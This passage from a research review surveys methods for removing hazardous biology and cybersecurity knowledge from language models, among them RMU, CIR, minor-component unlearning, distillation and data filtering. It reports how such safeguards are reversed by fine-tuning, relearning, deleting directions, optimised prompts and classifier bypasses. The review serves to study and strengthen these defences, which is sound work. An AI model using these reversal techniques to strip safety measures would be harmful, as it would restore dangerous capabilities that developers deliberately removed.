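RMU's developers mostly considered a case between these two, according to a comment by one of them on *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. In that case, a company lets customers fine-tune a model through its interface. The customer trains the original model and the company applies RMU afterward, so the customer's training can't undo it. According to a later comment, the developers had already acknowledged in their paper, with an experiment, that RMU was vulnerable to fine-tuning by people who hold the weights.

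This is a reasonable defence. Deleting directions and retraining both restored the accuracy that the model lost to RMU, but a customer who only has the interface can do neither after the company has applied RMU. Łucki and colleagues also restored much of that accuracy with optimised text, but they used the model's activations to find the text. The drawback is that the company has to run RMU again on every customer's model without damaging what the customer has just taught it.

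Instead of disabling knowledge, a company that runs the model can check requests and replies with a separate classifier, or replace an answer with "I don't know", as ARIA does. Rathi and Radford point out that people have found ways to get past such classifiers too, and that these take few resources, so disabling may still be useful as an extra layer.

Published weights come without those outer layers. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that safeguards that leave harmful knowledge in place remain vulnerable even to methods simpler than fine-tuning. Users may also undo a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

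### Edits that are harder to reverse

Unlearning may be easy to reverse because it mostly damages parts of the model that many facts share. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) explain that training can make "Paris" a less likely ending for "The capital of France is" by weakening the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of giving an answer after "is". In a small Llama model, they estimate that unlearning the French fact disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the French fact itself. Retraining on other facts then repairs the shared parts, which brings the French fact back.

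Sondej and Yang also compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. Retraining never raised accuracy above its level at the point when unlearning had increased the loss on retain-set text by 0.1%, so whatever the model had unlearned by then stayed unlearned. Deeb and Roger allowed a 5% decline in what the model should keep, which may be why they recovered so much of the unlearned knowledge. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may differ in other models.

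Their method, CIR, tries to leave the shared parts alone. When training updates a layer, each token contributes the product of two vectors: the activation a that enters the layer, and a gradient g that describes how the loss depends on the layer's output. CIR removes the common part of a before calculating the update:

a₁ = a − (a·m)m

a₂ = a₁ − Σ (a₁·vᵢ)vᵢ

Here m is the direction of the average activation, and the vᵢ are the 24 main directions of variation, known as principal components. CIR treats g the same way, with 36 components. What remains should be mostly specific to the fact.

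Sondej and Yang pair CIR with a loss that avoids one cause of large pushes. The cosine loss used in circuit breakers rewards adding a long vector at a right angle to the original activation. For example, adding (0, 10) to (1, 0) gives (1, 10), which lowers the cosine similarity to the original from 1 to 0.10, although the original content is still there. The dot product with the original stays at 1. Sondej and Yang therefore use a loss that reduces the dot product, and apply it to the outputs of MLP blocks before these enter the residual stream, a method they call MLP breaking.

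They tested the combination on Llama 3.1 8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others. CIR reduced accuracy after retraining 80 times as much on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity as the better of two earlier methods. The ratios are large because the earlier methods barely reduced accuracy. Biology accuracy could fall by only about 40 points before reaching chance, so the better earlier method must have lowered it by about half a point at most.

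CIR took one to two seconds per fact on a single GPU, excluding evaluation. But making a model safe would mean unlearning far more facts, and Sondej and Yang say good training data for this doesn't exist. Unlearning a fact in one language may also leave it available in another. In their small Llama model, an ordinary update against the English sentence about Paris affected the Russian version only 16% as strongly, and the Portuguese version 4%.

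### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured which parts of an activation change during unlearning and which parts return during relearning. They found the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP outputs on the forget set. Let hₒ be the output before unlearning, hᵤ the output after it, and hᵣ the output after relearning. The share of the change along component vₖ that relearning reverses is

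recovery = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ

A value of 1 means complete reversal. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant components, which account for most of the variation between activations. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but a much smaller share of the changes along minor components.

They derive an approximate formula for this:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only 2.3% along the minor one. The formula predicts slow recovery, not permanent loss, since 100 times as many steps would bring the minor component to 90% too. Xiao and colleagues argue that extra steps wouldn't help in practice, because minor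 components are specific to individual texts and the updates from different texts largely cancel. The formula also relies on a linear approximation, which suits only modest changes to the weights.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average direction and the leading principal components from each activation before calculating the forget loss. For RMU, the loss for each token becomes

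‖P(h) − c·u‖²

where P(h) is what is left of h. The loss no longer depends on the dominant components, so training has no direct reason to change them.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with Deeb and Roger's design. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. The table lists accuracy after unlearning, then after relearning.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
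|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 32.2% → 39.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

MCU alone barely helped RMU, and most of its benefit came only when it was combined with CIR. That combination also kept MMLU accuracy within a percentage point of the original 65.1%, whereas RMU alone lowered it to 52.8% in the cybersecurity experiment and 45.5% in the biology one. Xiao and colleagues also compared versions with nearly equal accuracy before relearning. Adding MCU to MLP breaking and CIR still lowered the score after relearning, from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

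The choice of components seems to matter, since ignoring the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones gave 37.6% on cybersecurity after relearning, about the same as without MCU. But MCU wasn't always the best addition. Replacing it with sharpness-aware minimization, which aims for weights where small changes affect the model's behaviour less, lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning to 28.5% but raised the biology score to 31.4%.

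Some of these differences are small for the size of the test. A fifth of the biology questions is about 29 questions, so the gap between 29.7% and 26.4% is about one question. Xiao and colleagues also define accuracy as the average probability of the correct option. A model that always gives the correct option 40% and each of the others 20% scores 40%, even though its most likely answer is always right. A model could therefore score near 25% and still have some usable knowledge.

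### Does resisting relearning mean the facts are gone?

In a second test, designed around how MCU works, Xiao and colleagues trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on 80% of the facts, then tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose to 35.8% on cybersecurity and 31.8% on biology with MLP breaking and CIR, but only to 28.7% and 28.0% with MCU added. A model unlearned with gradient ascent returned to about its original accuracy on both subjects.

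They describe this as a strictly stronger test because it directly targets the changes that MCU makes to the activations. But for the model with MCU, it recovered less on cybersecurity than ordinary relearning did (28.7% compared with 31.6%). The test also requires the original model, and anyone who had that wouldn't need to repair the unlearned one, so it is mainly useful for research.

Neither test shows whether the facts are gone. As Deeb and Roger acknowledge, a method could pass their test by hiding each fact separately. CIR and MCU might do this, because they are designed to avoid changes that many facts share. The activation-matching test has the same weakness, since it also repairs the model on some facts and tests it on others. Sondej and Yang got their best results by disrupting layers 6 to 12 of 32, and in that setup they trained only the first 12 layers. Any facts stored in later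 layers would still be there.

A method can also resist relearning while pushing activations outside their natural range. Activations on real text vary little along minor components, so a push along one of them has a larger Mahalanobis distance than a push of the same length along a dominant component. MCU may just disable the computation in a way that is harder to reverse. Xiao and colleagues did not test it against adversarial prompts or rounding of the weights. Deleting directions, which was effective against RMU, would be another useful test.

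The same uncertainty applies to training against probes. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* introduces a method that penalises a model whenever decoders can read the forgotten answers from its hidden activations. On a set of news articles, 19% less knowledge returned after relearning than with sharpness-aware minimization, so the method only partially resisted relearning.

Tamper-resistant training simulates attempts to relearn the knowledge and trains the model to withstand them. One of RMU's developers described one such method, TAR, as progress on RMU's weakness. However, O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model less fluent, and damaged unrelated abilities. They left it out of their own comparison, partly because it was resource-intensive and delicate. Results for such methods are hard to compare because researchers use different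 attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine attacks on 21 open models to make comparison easier.

### Training a new model on the old one's outputs

Another option is to keep an unlearned model's behaviour but discard its weights, by distilling it into a new model. The new model, called the student, starts with random weights and learns to reproduce the unlearned model's probabilities for the next token. If the unlearned model's outputs contain no information about the unwanted subject, the student has little opportunity to learn it.

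Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed why the starting weights matter. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model, and a third model with random starting weights, to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until each behaved almost identically to it. When they retrained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. The models had nearly the same outputs before retraining, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage must have come from its weights.

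In practice, nobody has a model that never saw the unwanted data, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Korean and on multiplication and division. The distilled students relearned more slowly than their teachers in every case, and some were close to models that had never seen the data. The RMU student did less well on arithmetic. Its teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best teacher.

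RMU's main weakness is that it leaves the model's later layers intact. Distillation is well suited to addressing this because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs and never receives those layers.

Training a new student from scratch is expensive, so the team also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

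θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, and α and β control the damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. A larger α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the data and used 60% to 80% as much computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

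These small models passed a demanding test in which Lee and colleagues retrained them on the forget set itself and compared them with a model that had never seen it. The comparison controls for what the retraining teaches. The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. When they applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, it slowed relearning of the WMDP subjects, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. They suspect that the model was trained too little, because the distillation text was only 0.015% as large as the original pretraining data.

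The WMDP experiment also used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. Dividing by 0.75 would restore the weights, so this step removes no information, and any removal must have happened during the distillation that followed. The experiment had no Gemma model trained without the hazardous text for comparison. Lee and colleagues measured relearning, so it would be worth testing whether using probes or deleting directions could recover anything from the larger model.

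### Leaving the data out

Developers filter pretraining data because a model can't output facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues listed terms from the papers in the WMDP biology forget set and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. One version of their filter discarded all flagged documents. Another used a classifier to check some of them and restored those that seemed harmless. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. They saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

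O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms, but they think obtaining good data could be the harder part, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

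The advantage of filtering seems to grow with scale. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual medical tokens from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers the worry that a model must understand a subject to decline to discuss it.

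A smaller study suggests that filtering alone can be easy to overcome. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and also trained the model against some of them during pretraining, taking one step of gradient ascent on the removed text after every 50 ordinary steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives results for models of about 1 billion parameters.

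| Method | Tokens needed | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Filtering withstood 300 million tokens of retraining in one study and only 100,000 in the other, but the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted text. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning many facts. By the end of the longest retraining, the model with suppression during pretraining was no better protected on medical questions than the token-filtered one.

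Glarou and Jaggi's results also complicate using relearning speed as a test of removal. Their suppressed model needed 20 times as much text to reach the target as a model that had never seen the filtered documents. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the second model never had the knowledge, so something in the suppressed model's weights must have obstructed learning. Slow relearning after CIR or MCU could have a similar cause.

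In models with several billion parameters, filtering has the best evidence of any method covered here that the knowledge is absent. The models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted retraining on harmless and hazardous text. Directly optimised changes to their activations raised their multiple-choice scores but had little success when the test scored each answer separately, which suggests that the changes helped the models guess. However, the unfiltered model answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so the result may not hold for models that know much more. It also doesn't extend to tendencies such as producing toxic text, which filtering seems less able to prevent. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the effect of filtering lasts in models trained on proteins instead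 of text.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a research paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A company that runs its own model could use this to give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material while keeping the database from everyone else.

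A filtered model can still use a fact it reads in the prompt. Disabling can help here, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. When the team added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract. They also became more resistant to example questions in the prompt.

That protection still depends on who can change the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested defences alone and in combination, and none withstood fine-tuning together with a relevant paper's abstract in the prompt. They add that the model may contribute little in such cases, because someone who can find the paper can also read it.
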